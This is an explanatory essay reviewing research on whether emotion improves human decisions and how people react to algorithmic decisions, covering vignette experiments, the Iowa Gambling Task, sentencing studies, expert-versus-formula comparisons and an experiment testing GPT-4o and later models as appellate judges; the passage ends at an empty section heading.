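# Emotional Judgement as a Human Strength, and How People React to Decisions Made by AI

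## Emotional decisions, algorithmic decisions and how reactions are measured

Emotional judgement is the part of decision-making that rests on feeling, such as a manager's warmth towards a candidate, a judge's pity for a defendant or a doctor's worry about a patient. People often describe it as what a human can bring to a decision and a machine cannot. Psychologists, along with economists, lawyers and neuroscientists, have tested that idea for several decades, and they have run more tests as computers have taken over decisions that people used to make.

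An engineer, one of several thousand applicants, sends a résumé and a personal statement to a technology company and receives a short rejection email a week later. The email is identical in two versions of this example. In one, a manager read the application and rejected it. In the other, a computer program scored the application below a cut-off, and nobody at the company looked at it.

People often confuse four questions here. Did the manager's feelings make the decision better than the program's? Do people believe that they did? What does the engineer feel on learning who, or what, decided? Does the engineer then accept the rejection, complain, apply again or avoid the company? Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The manager may have chosen worse because of a liking for applicants from a familiar university, while everyone involved credits the manager with insight.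 The engineer may resent the program and still use the same job site next week because the vacancies are there. An experiment in which people resent algorithmic rejections is therefore no evidence that managers choose better.

Cases like this are no longer unusual. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, lists hiring systems and predictive diagnostics in medicine among the ways the public encounters AI. In American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to offend again, but the judge still makes the decision.

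### The basic terms

Emotions can enter a decision in two ways. An integral emotion comes from the decision itself, while an incidental emotion comes from something unrelated but still influences the decision. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, uses fear to illustrate the difference. An investor choosing between two investments feels integral fear if they are afraid of losing money, and incidental fear if they are nervous about giving a speech. Lerner and colleagues consider integral emotions a defensible input to a decision, but these emotions don't always improve it. Fear of flying, for example, is integral to the choice between flying and driving, and it leads some people to drive, although driving the same distance is much more likely to kill them.

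An algorithmic decision is one that a computer procedure makes about a person or case without a human choosing the outcome. The procedure may be a one-line rule (reject anyone without a degree), a statistical model, or an AI model that reads the applicant's personal statement. If a human sees the algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision, as in the court example, the decision is hybrid.

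Mind perception is the everyday judgement of what mental life another being has. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters, including an infant, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot, Kismet. In most surveys, respondents compared pairs of characters on one mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain. Statistical analysis grouped the eighteen capacities into two scales. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel. It covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan and act on purpose. It covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. A being can score high on one scale and low on the other, as God did with high agency and low experience.

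In that list, recognising an emotion belongs to agency, while having one belongs to experience. "The program cannot feel" and "the program cannot tell how I feel" are therefore separate complaints, and software that detects anger in a caller's voice addresses only the second.

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm, even when the algorithm performs at least as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. They asked participants to use application data to predict how well business students had done. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would set their bonus, worth up to ten dollars. The model forecast better, but participants who had seen it make mistakes chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform them.

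Algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave everyone the same numerical advice and changed only its label. People moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This result is compatible with the 2015 experiments. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in those experiments who had not yet seen the model at work chose it more often than they chose themselves, though later writers cite the experiments as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. Aversion and appreciation are both best understood as preferences in particular settings.

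Both teams also measured acceptance, meaning whether people choose, follow, comply with or contest an automated decision or adviser. Acceptance differs from an opinion about AI, but Biały and colleagues complain that the literature often treats the two as interchangeable.

Procedural fairness is how fair the way of reaching a decision seems, regardless of whether the outcome is welcome. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, opens with an example from New Jersey. In the 1980s the state tried to relieve its courts by sending car-accident claims worth up to 15,000 dollars to quick, informal arbitration hearings. The number of hearings went up. Few of these claims would have reached trial anyway, and the new hearings mostly replaced private settlements, whose share fell from 92 to 45 percent. Litigants rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving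 money. Researchers call this chance to speak "voice", and MacCoun lists it with respectful treatment as two especially important parts of a fair process.

It is unclear whether the program's procedure was fairer to the rejected engineer than a manager's would have been. The program applied the same rule to every applicant, which a manager who had already read hundreds of résumés might not have done, but applicants cannot explain their side to a scoring program.

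Studies that report on "fairness" also differ in what they measure. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies and distinguished procedural fairness from distributive fairness (who gets what), informational fairness (whether people get an explanation) and interpersonal fairness (here, respect for privacy and protected data). In the reviewed studies, some computer scientists reduced procedural fairness to which personal data goes into the model, while social scientists usually also asked whether decisions were consistent and open to revision.

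### The standard experiment

Nearly 60 percent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on surveys, and only 12.4 percent put an experiment inside a survey. Researchers can learn from a plain survey that people dislike AI in hiring, but not how much of that dislike is about the AI and how much is about hiring itself. Vignette experiments separate the two by using versions of a short written story, called a vignette, that differ only in who makes the decision.

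*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) is a clear example of the design. In its hiring story, a technology company is looking for engineers, Alex submits a résumé and a personal statement, and either "the algorithm" or "the manager" reviews thousands of applicants. Each participant reads only one version, assigned at random. With enough participants, the two groups will have similar mixes of prior opinions and moods, so a difference in their answers suggests that the decider caused it.

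Participants assigned to the algorithm also read a definition, so that they had roughly the same thing in mind. It described an algorithm as rules that a computer follows, here deciding "autonomously without human intervention". Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. Lee measured fairness by asking how fair or unfair it was for Alex that the algorithm (or the manager) did this, and trust by asking how far participants trusted the decider to make good-quality decisions. To measure emotion, Lee asked how far they agreed that the decision would make Alex feel happy, joyful, proud, disappointed, angry and frustrated. At the end, Lee asked who had made the decision in the story, to check that participants had noticed.

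Lee reversed the answers to the three negative words, so that a 7 for "angry" counts as 1 and a 6 as 2, then averaged all six answers into a single emotion score. A high score means good feeling. The average is convenient, but it doesn't show which feeling changed, because a drop in pride lowers the score as much as an equal rise in anger.

Other studies vary more than one thing at a time. *Humans versus machines* used 42 short descriptions of decisions by banks, employers, prisons and employment agencies, and gave each respondent one from each setting. The descriptions differed in the degree of automation, the data and the action involved, so the design can cover partly automated decisions as well as purely human and purely algorithmic ones.

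### From two averages to an effect size

In an example with invented numbers, ten people take part in an experiment of this kind, five in each group, and rate how fair the rejection was.

| Decider in the story | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Algorithm | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.58 |

The manager scores one point higher. Whether one point is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway, and the standard deviation captures that. For the manager group, the distances from the mean are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 10; dividing by one fewer than the number of raters gives 2.5, and the square root of 2.5 is 1.58. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation:

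*d* = (5 − 4) / 1.58 = 0.63

When the two groups have different standard deviations, *s*₁ and *s*₂, researchers divide by a pooled one:

*s* = √[((*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2)]

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. The division removes the units, so a study with seven-point scales and a study with a hundred-point scale become comparable. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, depend on this. The sign of *d* depends only on which mean comes first in the subtraction, so readers have to check whether a positive number favours the human or the algorithm.

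A more intuitive way to read *d* is as the chance that a randomly chosen person from one group scores above a randomly chosen person from the other. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes, gives this chance as Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A chance of 50 percent means no difference, and *d* = 0.63 gives 67 percent. In the invented data, the manager's rating is higher in 15 of the 25 possible pairs, equal in 4 and lower in 6. Counting each tie as half gives 17 out of 25, or 68 percent.

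The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating a *d* of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. *Meaningful Associations Redux*, a guide to interpreting effect sizes, warns that these labels take no account of context. A small loss of trust matters more in a national cancer screening programme than in a music recommender. *d* also can't be used on its own to judge whether a result is due to chance, because it doesn't take the number of participants into account. With five people per group, a gap at least as large as the one in the invented example would occur by chance about one time in three.

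Logg and colleagues asked participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them the advice "163 pounds", and had them guess again. Each participant's score was the change in their guess divided by the distance from their first guess to the advice, so someone who went from 143 to 153 scored 0.5. Participants who thought the advice came from other people averaged 0.30 (standard deviation 0.35), and those who thought it came from an algorithm averaged 0.45 (standard deviation 0.37). Dividing the difference of 0.15 by the pooled standard deviation of 0.36 gives a *d* of 0.42, a little under Cohen's "medium". Both descriptions of the advice were true, because an algorithm had produced it by averaging the guesses of 415 people.

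### Three weaknesses of the method

Participants in a vignette experiment spend a few minutes on an imaginary applicant and then give a numerical rating, with no job of their own at stake. *The shallow of your smile*, a vignette study of software that alters the emotion in a voice, acknowledges that a story may provoke weaker reactions than the real event would. Vignettes can also exaggerate reactions. Lerner and colleagues report that feelings return to normal faster than people expect, so a participant who imagines the applicant still angry a month later is probably wrong.

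MacCoun, defending artificial experiments on procedural fairness, argues that artificiality is a reason to check a result in the field, not proof that it is false. In that older literature, field checks in courts, police stops and workplaces mostly confirmed the results. Researchers have had less time to run such checks on algorithmic decisions. Lee does cite one encouraging laboratory study, in which people dividing up a real task also found an algorithm's division less fair than a human one.

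Many ratings are also about someone else's feelings. Lee asked how Alex would feel, on the grounds that people answer more honestly about a third person than about themselves. But a participant who does not mind algorithms may still believe that most applicants find them insulting, and will then report that Alex would feel bad. The ratings are therefore partly evidence of what people believe about emotion, which was a separate question in the engineer's case. Studies that put participants in the applicant's place, or that reject them for something real, avoid this problem.

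The descriptions also go out of date. Lee collected the ratings in September 2016, when defining an algorithm as a set of rules matched most people's experience. Starke and colleagues finished their search in March 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so none of their 39 studies can reflect it. A participant who reads "an AI reviews the applications" in 2026 has quite possibly talked to an AI that day. Lee expected this kind of change, noting that speech recognition was once a task only for humans and that the list of such tasks would keep changing. If a recent experiment finds milder reactions than an old one, people may have grown more tolerant, or they may be picturing a more capable machine. Repeating the old wording with new participants helps only in part, because people no longer picture the same thing when they read "algorithm".

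## Whether emotion makes human decisions better

A judge who feels pity for a young defendant who has apologised to the victim may pass a lighter sentence than usual. The pity could be a strength in three ways. It could make the decision more accurate, if defendants who show remorse reoffend less and the judge detects remorse in a face or tone of voice that no form records. It could make the decision morally better, if someone who repents deserves mercy whether or not they are less likely to reoffend. It could also help the people affected recognise the decision as just, because they can see that somebody understood what had happened to them.

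The same emotion can make a decision better in one sense and worse in another. If a judge shows a young man mercy out of pity and he robs a shop a week later, pity misled the judge about the risk, though mercy may still have been right given what the judge knew. The victim may see the pity as an insult.

Studies also differ in what they compare. A few researchers have come close to changing a person's emotion while holding everything else constant. Many more have compared a person with a formula, but a person's decisions also depend on local knowledge, habits, tiredness, prejudice and discretion, which is the freedom to set a rule aside. When a formula outperforms a judge, any of these may have affected the result, and the part that emotion played remains unknown.

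### Damasio's patients

The best-known argument that people need emotion to choose well comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) traces the argument back to two patients. The first, Phineas Gage, was a railway foreman who survived a blasting accident in 1848 that drove an iron rod through his skull. He had no obvious loss of intellect, but could no longer hold down a job and made risky financial decisions. At least one later critic disputes Damasio's account of the case. The second patient, known in the literature as EVR, lost much the same region of the brain after a tumour. This was the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. EVR scored normally or better on tests of memory, attention and even social knowledge, but kept choosing unsuitable friends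 and business partners.

Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa then found that patients with this damage reacted abnormally to emotional pictures but normally to neutral ones. Damasio concluded that the loss of emotion had caused their bad decisions. He called this explanation the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" comes from the Greek word for body).

According to the hypothesis, when a choice turns out badly, the body reacts with a jolt or a sinking stomach, and the brain stores the link between that kind of choice and that reaction. When a similar option comes up again, the brain brings back the bodily state, or a simulation of it, before the person has finished thinking. This state marks the option, whether or not the person notices the feeling. In Damasio's words, a bad marker works as an "alarm bell" and a good one as a "beacon of incentive". The markers remove most of the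 options early, leaving only a few to reason about carefully. For example, someone whom a charming acquaintance asks for a second loan may feel uneasy well before working out the odds of getting the money back.

This is integral emotion, because it comes from the option being considered. The claim is mainly about accuracy, in that people without markers make choices that go badly by their own standards.

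### The Iowa Gambling Task

To test the idea, the Iowa team built a card game. A player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and is told to win as much as possible. The player may switch decks at any time and does not know that the game will stop after 100 cards. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the original schedule of gains and penalties card by card.

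| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in each ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | five, between $150 and $350, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck A pay 1,000 dollars but carry 1,250 in penalties, while ten from deck C pay 500 and carry 250. A player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose 2,500 dollars, more than the opening loan, while one who took them all from C and D would gain 2,500. The bad decks look better at first, though. A player can draw eight cards in a row from deck B and collect 800 dollars before any penalty.

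In the first experiment, 44 healthy volunteers gradually moved towards C and D, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B to the end. EVR played on several occasions and never improved. In a second experiment, the team measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and is a rough measure of arousal. Both groups reacted after a win or a loss, but only the healthy players also began to react in the seconds before choosing a card, and they reacted more strongly before choosing from a bad deck.

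In a third experiment, from 1997, the Iowa team stopped ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards to ask what they knew about the game. Healthy players began to favour the good decks, and to sweat before choosing from the bad ones, before they could say which decks were which. About 30 percent of them never came to understand the game but still played normally, while half the patients did understand it and still chose badly. The team concluded that knowing the right choice was neither necessary nor sufficient for making it, and that the bodily signal helped guide healthy players' choices.

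### Objections to the card game

Maia and McClelland suspected that the interviewers' questions had been too vague. Players asked to "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" could easily leave out some of what they knew. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), twenty students answered the original questions and another twenty answered a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the one deck they would choose if they had to stay with it. Both groups played about equally well. From the first round of questions, after twenty cards, most players who answered the detailed questionnaire could identify a deck that had paid best so far, and they named the right deck more reliably than they chose it. Because these players could say why their good choices were good, no unconscious signal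 is needed to explain those choices.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that the hypothesis had always been about emotion, and that it did not matter whether players were conscious of what they knew. The Iowa team thought the new result supported them, because it was another case of people knowing the right answer and not acting on it. Maia and McClelland (2005) had a simpler explanation for that gap, which was that a sensible player who is still unsure keeps trying the other decks to learn more about them. Dunn and colleagues regard the Iowa reply as a retreat, because the laboratory had earlier emphasised signals that work before conscious knowledge does. They add that without the unconscious part, the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from other theories.

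The sweating may also have another explanation. In the original game the bad decks also have the largest swings, so a player may sweat because the next card could cost 1,250 dollars, whatever the deck's long-run value. In 2002, Tomb and colleagues tested this by giving the *good* decks the large swings instead. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. Damasio's group replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative. They may be right, but skin conductance shows arousal without showing whether it is pleasant, so sweating would then not indicate which deck to avoid.

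Later research has found only a weak link between anticipatory sweating and success at the task. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) pooled fifteen studies and found a correlation of 0.22, which means that differences in sweating account for about five percent of the variation in scores. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) reports a choice experiment with shifting payoffs that did not support the hypothesis. It also cites a study by Fernie and Tunney in which players did well although their skin conductance did not differ between the decks at any stage.

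Researchers also disagree about which ability the brain damage impairs. Decks A and B look best early on, so players have to drop a habit that has been winning them money. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and patients with ventromedial damage are bad at it even in very simple tasks. Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer had their early advantage, and the patients then played about as well as healthy people. If the patients lacked the emotional signals that tell good decks from bad, they should have done badly in this version too. Bechara and colleagues responded that dropping a habit requires a "stop" signal, which is itself emotional. Maia and McClelland pointed to direct connections from the ventromedial region to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions, and argued that a signal need not go through the body when it can take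 that route.

If bodily signals help people decide, blocking them should make people play worse. Dunn and colleagues review several tests of this. Patients with spinal cord injuries in the neck, who receive little feedback from the body below, played as well as healthy volunteers. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that removes bodily responses such as changes in sweating and heart rate, played better. Defenders of the hypothesis can always reply that some channel remained open, such as hormones or the face, or that the brain simulated the body's signals. Dunn and colleagues doubt that anyone could block all of these channels at once, which makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. They still call it an elegant theory in need of more evidence, and *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015) reports that the theory's defenders consider none of the objections fatal.

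The patients do have difficulties in life and trouble with the original card game. It is much less certain that missing emotion causes these problems, because the same damage impairs both emotion and reversal learning, and the game does not test emotion separately.

Even if Damasio were entirely right, that would not settle whether feeling gives people an advantage over machines. A very simple program could play the Iowa game by keeping a running average of what each deck has paid. After the first large penalty, deck B's average falls below zero, and the program moves to whichever deck has done better. It needs no marker, because it acts directly on its calculation. Damasio's theory is about how people get from knowing to doing. It gives a reason not to take emotion out of a person, but it doesn't show that emotion is necessary for deciding well. Bechara and colleagues also concede that emotion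 sometimes does harm, since patients who lack normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people in certain tasks.

### The same patients on moral questions

Moral dilemmas lack the clear standard of success that money provides. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with ventromedial damage, twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven involved harm at some distance, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. Twenty-one involved direct harm, such as pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar. An independent group rated the direct harms as more emotional, at 5.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.0 for the distant ones.

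The design addresses an old dispute over whether emotion shapes moral judgements or results from them. Brain scans show that emotional areas are active during moral judgement, but the feeling might come after the verdict. If so, people with blunted emotion should judge just like everyone else.

The patients answered much as healthy people did on the non-moral scenarios and the distant harms, and differed only on direct harm. Healthy people easily rejected eight of the direct-harm scenarios, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and the patients rejected all eight too. The other thirteen set a strong reason to act against a strong aversion to the act, as when someone must smother a baby to save several people. In each of these, a larger share of the patients than of the healthy group approved the act. Overall, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those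 of the healthy group. If 20 percent of healthy people approved, for example, about 54 percent of patients would. The estimate is rough because there were only six patients, and it only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

Koenigs and colleagues propose that patients who feel little horror at the act fall back on rules they can state, such as saving the greater number. Those rules are enough when they all lead to the same answer, as with the abandoned baby. The experiment comes closer to isolating emotion than the card game, because the patients' general intelligence and explicit knowledge of moral norms were largely intact, and their answers differed from other people's only in cases where emotion could help settle a conflict.

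Less emotion does not explain every effect of ventromedial damage, though. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, giving up money apparently out of anger. Koenigs and colleagues argue that the damage blunts concern for others and also weakens control over frustration. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) notes instead that the players in the money game had something to lose, whereas the people judging dilemmas only said what someone ought to do, and nobody knows what they would do on the bridge.

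Anyone who thinks that pushing the man is wrong will say the dilemmas show that emotion improves moral judgement. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, may say that the patients judged better than the healthy volunteers. The data do not show which view is right. Evidence that such patients neglect intention is harder to count in their favour. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) reviews findings that they judge acts mainly by results, and so misjudge attempted harm and accidents. Few people, and hardly any legal system, would treat a failed poisoning as minor because the victim survived. But the review attributes the neglect partly to difficulty in considering anything outside the patients' current experience, which may be a failure of imagination as much as of feeling.

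### Judges after a football loss

Incidental emotion, unlike the emotion discussed so far, comes from something unrelated to the decision, and it is hard to describe as a strength in any of the three senses. In their 2018 paper *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, the economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan studied juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012. They compared sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team lost a game it was expected to win with sentences in other weeks. After such a loss, judges gave young defendants sentences roughly a month longer, when the average sentence was well over a year. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games that were expected to be close.

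A football score has nothing to do with the merits of the cases heard on Monday, so the comparison resembles an experiment. Eren and Mocan could not measure the judges' moods, but they found that the effect came from judges who had taken their own degrees at the university, as one would expect if disappointment were the cause. Black defendants bore most of the effect. Of the studies of real decisions in this section, theirs comes closest to isolating emotion. The error it finds is arbitrary and unfairly distributed, and the defendants had no way of knowing that a game had affected their cases.

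Laboratory work suggests that other unrelated feelings can interfere with decisions. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* (2024) reports that disgust unrelated to the decks interfered with choices in the Iowa card game.

A sentencing formula would not use football results. It could have other faults, and if it were based on past decisions like these, it could be unfair to the same defendants. Eren and Mocan did not test a formula, so their study identifies a harm from emotion without showing that removing the judge would produce better sentences overall.

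### Experts against formulas

Psychologists began making that direct comparison long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining the same kind of information about a person, for instance to predict whether a prisoner on parole would offend again. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information mentally, while in statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines it, often by adding up a few weighted facts. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them the rule did at least as well as the experts.

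William Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and behaviour in 2000. On average, the rules were about ten percent more accurate than the experts. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules clearly outperformed the experts in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts clearly outperformed the rules in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experience did not close the gap. Experts also did relatively worse when the information included an interview, where one might expect human sensitivity to help.

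Meehl allowed for exceptions. In a well-known example, a formula predicts with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should overrule the formula because it lacks this fact, which a person could use without feeling any emotion. Studies in this tradition compare discretion with rules only on accuracy. They do not separate errors caused by emotion, such as an interviewer's liking for a candidate, from other errors, such as misremembering the candidate's answers.

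Under New York law, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must consider only the risk that the defendant will not return to court. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) discusses a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues gave a machine-learning model the same information that judges had at the hearing. The model predicted this risk much better than the judges did, and Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using it could have cut the number of people in jail by 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Posner and Saran caution that many judges were also weighing public safety and the seriousness of the charge, which they were legally required to ignore. The model is more accurate at the task the law set, but that does not settle the moral and political question of whether judges were wrong to consider other factors.

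In practice, judges usually make bail decisions with the help of an algorithm's risk score, which they may override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10 percent made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm.

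Angelova and her co-authors offer suggestive evidence about what the successful judges add. These judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have, like Meehl's observer who knows about the broken leg, and they overreacted less to striking events. The researchers did not measure emotion. The nearest thing to it in their account is alarm at a vivid recent crime, and the weaker judges appear to give way to it.

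### Sympathy in a war crimes appeal

Unlike the predictions in all these comparisons, most of a judge's work can't be checked against what happened. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed an experiment on decisions that can't be checked this way, first for 31 American federal judges and later for 91 law students. Posner and Saran repeated it with GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024.

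The participants decided an appeal based on a real case before the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that murdered civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The appeal depended on whether the law required his support to have been "specifically directed" at the crimes. Participants received the facts, both sides' arguments, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier decision of the appeals court. Courts are expected to take such a precedent seriously, but in this case the court was free to depart from it. Half the participants got a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and half got one that supported reversing it.

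Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant. In one version he was Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped run a reconciliation commission. In the other he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's later behaviour should matter to the legal question.

The choice of defendant affected the judges' decisions. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, they upheld it every time for Vuković, the unsympathetic defendant, but only about 40 percent of the time for Horvat. GPT-4o, which was run 25 times on each version, upheld Horvat's conviction in all 25 runs and Vuković's in 24. Across the whole experiment, judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's conviction, and the precedent had no reliable influence on them. GPT-4o was 22 points less likely to uphold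 a conviction when the precedent favoured overturning it, and the choice of defendant made little difference. The students behaved much as GPT-4o did.

Posner and Saran describe this as a contrast between formalists, who apply the legal rules, and realists, who let policy and morality affect the outcome. The experiment does not quite isolate emotion as the cause, because nobody measured what the judges felt. Horvat and Vuković differ in nationality as well as remorse, so a judge may have reacted to either. A judge might also have reasoned, without emotion, that a man who regrets the violence probably did not intend to further it. Posner and Saran accept that this would make the details legally relevant. Only about eight judges saw each of the four versions, and they had an hour. They also upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversing it, which nobody has explained.

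Newer models complicate the contrast between human sympathy and machine rules. The first version of the paper (2025) concluded that the AI was "a formalist judge, not a human judge". For the 2026 version, Posner and Saran ran the experiment fourteen more times, using GPT-4o and six later models at different randomness settings. In twelve of these runs, the verdicts were still closer to the students' than to the judges'. But of the eight runs in which a model read every document in full, three showed a sympathy effect like the judges', one treated the sympathetic man more harshly, and four showed no effect, including both runs with Gemini 3 Pro, the newest Google model tested. Sympathy swayed GPT-4.1 at one randomness setting but not the other.

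Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because its limited memory forced them to feed it summaries of the longest documents. But by their own account, they summarised the trial judgment and the precedent, while the details about remorse appeared only in the agreed facts and the two sides' arguments, which GPT-4o received word for word. A difference between the models themselves seems more likely to be the cause. In any case, a sympathy effect in a model's verdicts doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

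Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students, and hardly anyone believes that students make better judges than judges do. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students can be worse judges in general and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm. A *Washington Post* commentary, excerpted by the University of Chicago Law School, suggested that the result could show either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom.

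The experiment can't show whether the judges' verdicts were accurate, because no later event can prove a verdict on "specific direction" right, and real panels of the tribunal had ruled both ways. The judges' leniency looks morally better if remorse should soften the law's treatment of a person, and worse if remorse should affect only the sentence and not the finding of guilt. Posner and Saran also defend discretion more generally, arguing that rules are always incomplete and that judges who bend them can avoid absurd results and keep the public's confidence. But a judge who bends a rule out of sympathy for Horvat denies Vuković the same leniency, even though the evidence about what each man did in the war is the same.

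Whether the losing side could recognise such a decision as just depends partly on the reasons it receives. Every participant wrote a short explanation, and no judge mentioned sympathy. Like GPT-4o, the judges wrote about law, but they cited the precedent in 61 percent of their explanations, compared with 99 percent for GPT-4o. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite verdict. Vuković would read a legal argument with no sign that his manner had counted against him, so he could not contest its influence. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting an AI that copied human judges perfectly, by deciding on sympathy and then explaining itself in terms of rules. The human judges in their data had already decided cases that way.

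## Why people regard emotion as the human part of judgement

The evidence on whether feeling improves decisions is mixed, but few people consult it before concluding that feeling is what humans add to judgement. They usually assume that machines can plan and calculate but cannot feel, and infer that any task they think requires feeling needs a human.

Any of these steps can be wrong. Machines may handle emotion better than people assume, and a task may need less feeling than people think. A task that does involve emotion may also need only part of what people mean by the word. They may mean recognising what someone feels, as a clerk does on noticing that a customer is annoyed, displaying an emotion, as with a smile or a sympathetic sentence, or actually feeling it. The first two are possible without the third, since an actor can display grief without feeling it and a con artist can recognise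 that someone is lonely without being lonely.

### Agency without experience

A 2007 survey identified agency and experience as the two scales on which people perceive minds. Respondents gave the robot Kismet a moderate amount of agency, between a chimpanzee's and a five-year-old girl's, but about as much experience as a dead woman.

Gray and colleagues also found that the two scales were related to different moral judgements. They asked participants which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a death, and which would be more painful for the participant to harm. Judgements about punishment correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22), while reluctance to harm correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). People who see a machine as having agency but no experience can therefore blame it for a decision and still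 believe that it cannot care about the person affected. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later linked this perception of an incomplete mind to people's dislike of machines making moral decisions, though a machine's perceived lack of feeling can also make it seem fair.

Machines have changed a great deal since Kismet, but people's ratings of them have changed much less. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, ranging from a plate to an adult human. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated them on scales from 0 to 100. For experience, participants rated how far each entity could feel pain and pleasure, whether physical or emotional.

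People's ratings of ChatGPT for pain and pleasure were statistically indistinguishable from their ratings of a rock. Adult humans averaged 97, and no AI system reached 17. On agency, which covered planning and self-control, the AI systems averaged between 22 and 39. Cicero, a program that negotiates with other players in the board game Diplomacy, scored highest, about level with a toddler. Jennie, a robot puppy, was rated lowest of the 14 systems on agency and highest on experience, though still well below an ant for feeling. A lifelike body and a role as a companion apparently lead people to attribute more feeling to an AI than intelligence does.

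People's views vary around these averages. Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative American survey in which 10 percent of people believed ChatGPT was sentient, and an experiment in which people rated it higher on both scales after reading its answers to three short prompts. Their own participants judged ChatGPT from a description that mentioned answering questions and providing information, so regular users might rate it differently.

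### Jobs for thinking and jobs for feeling

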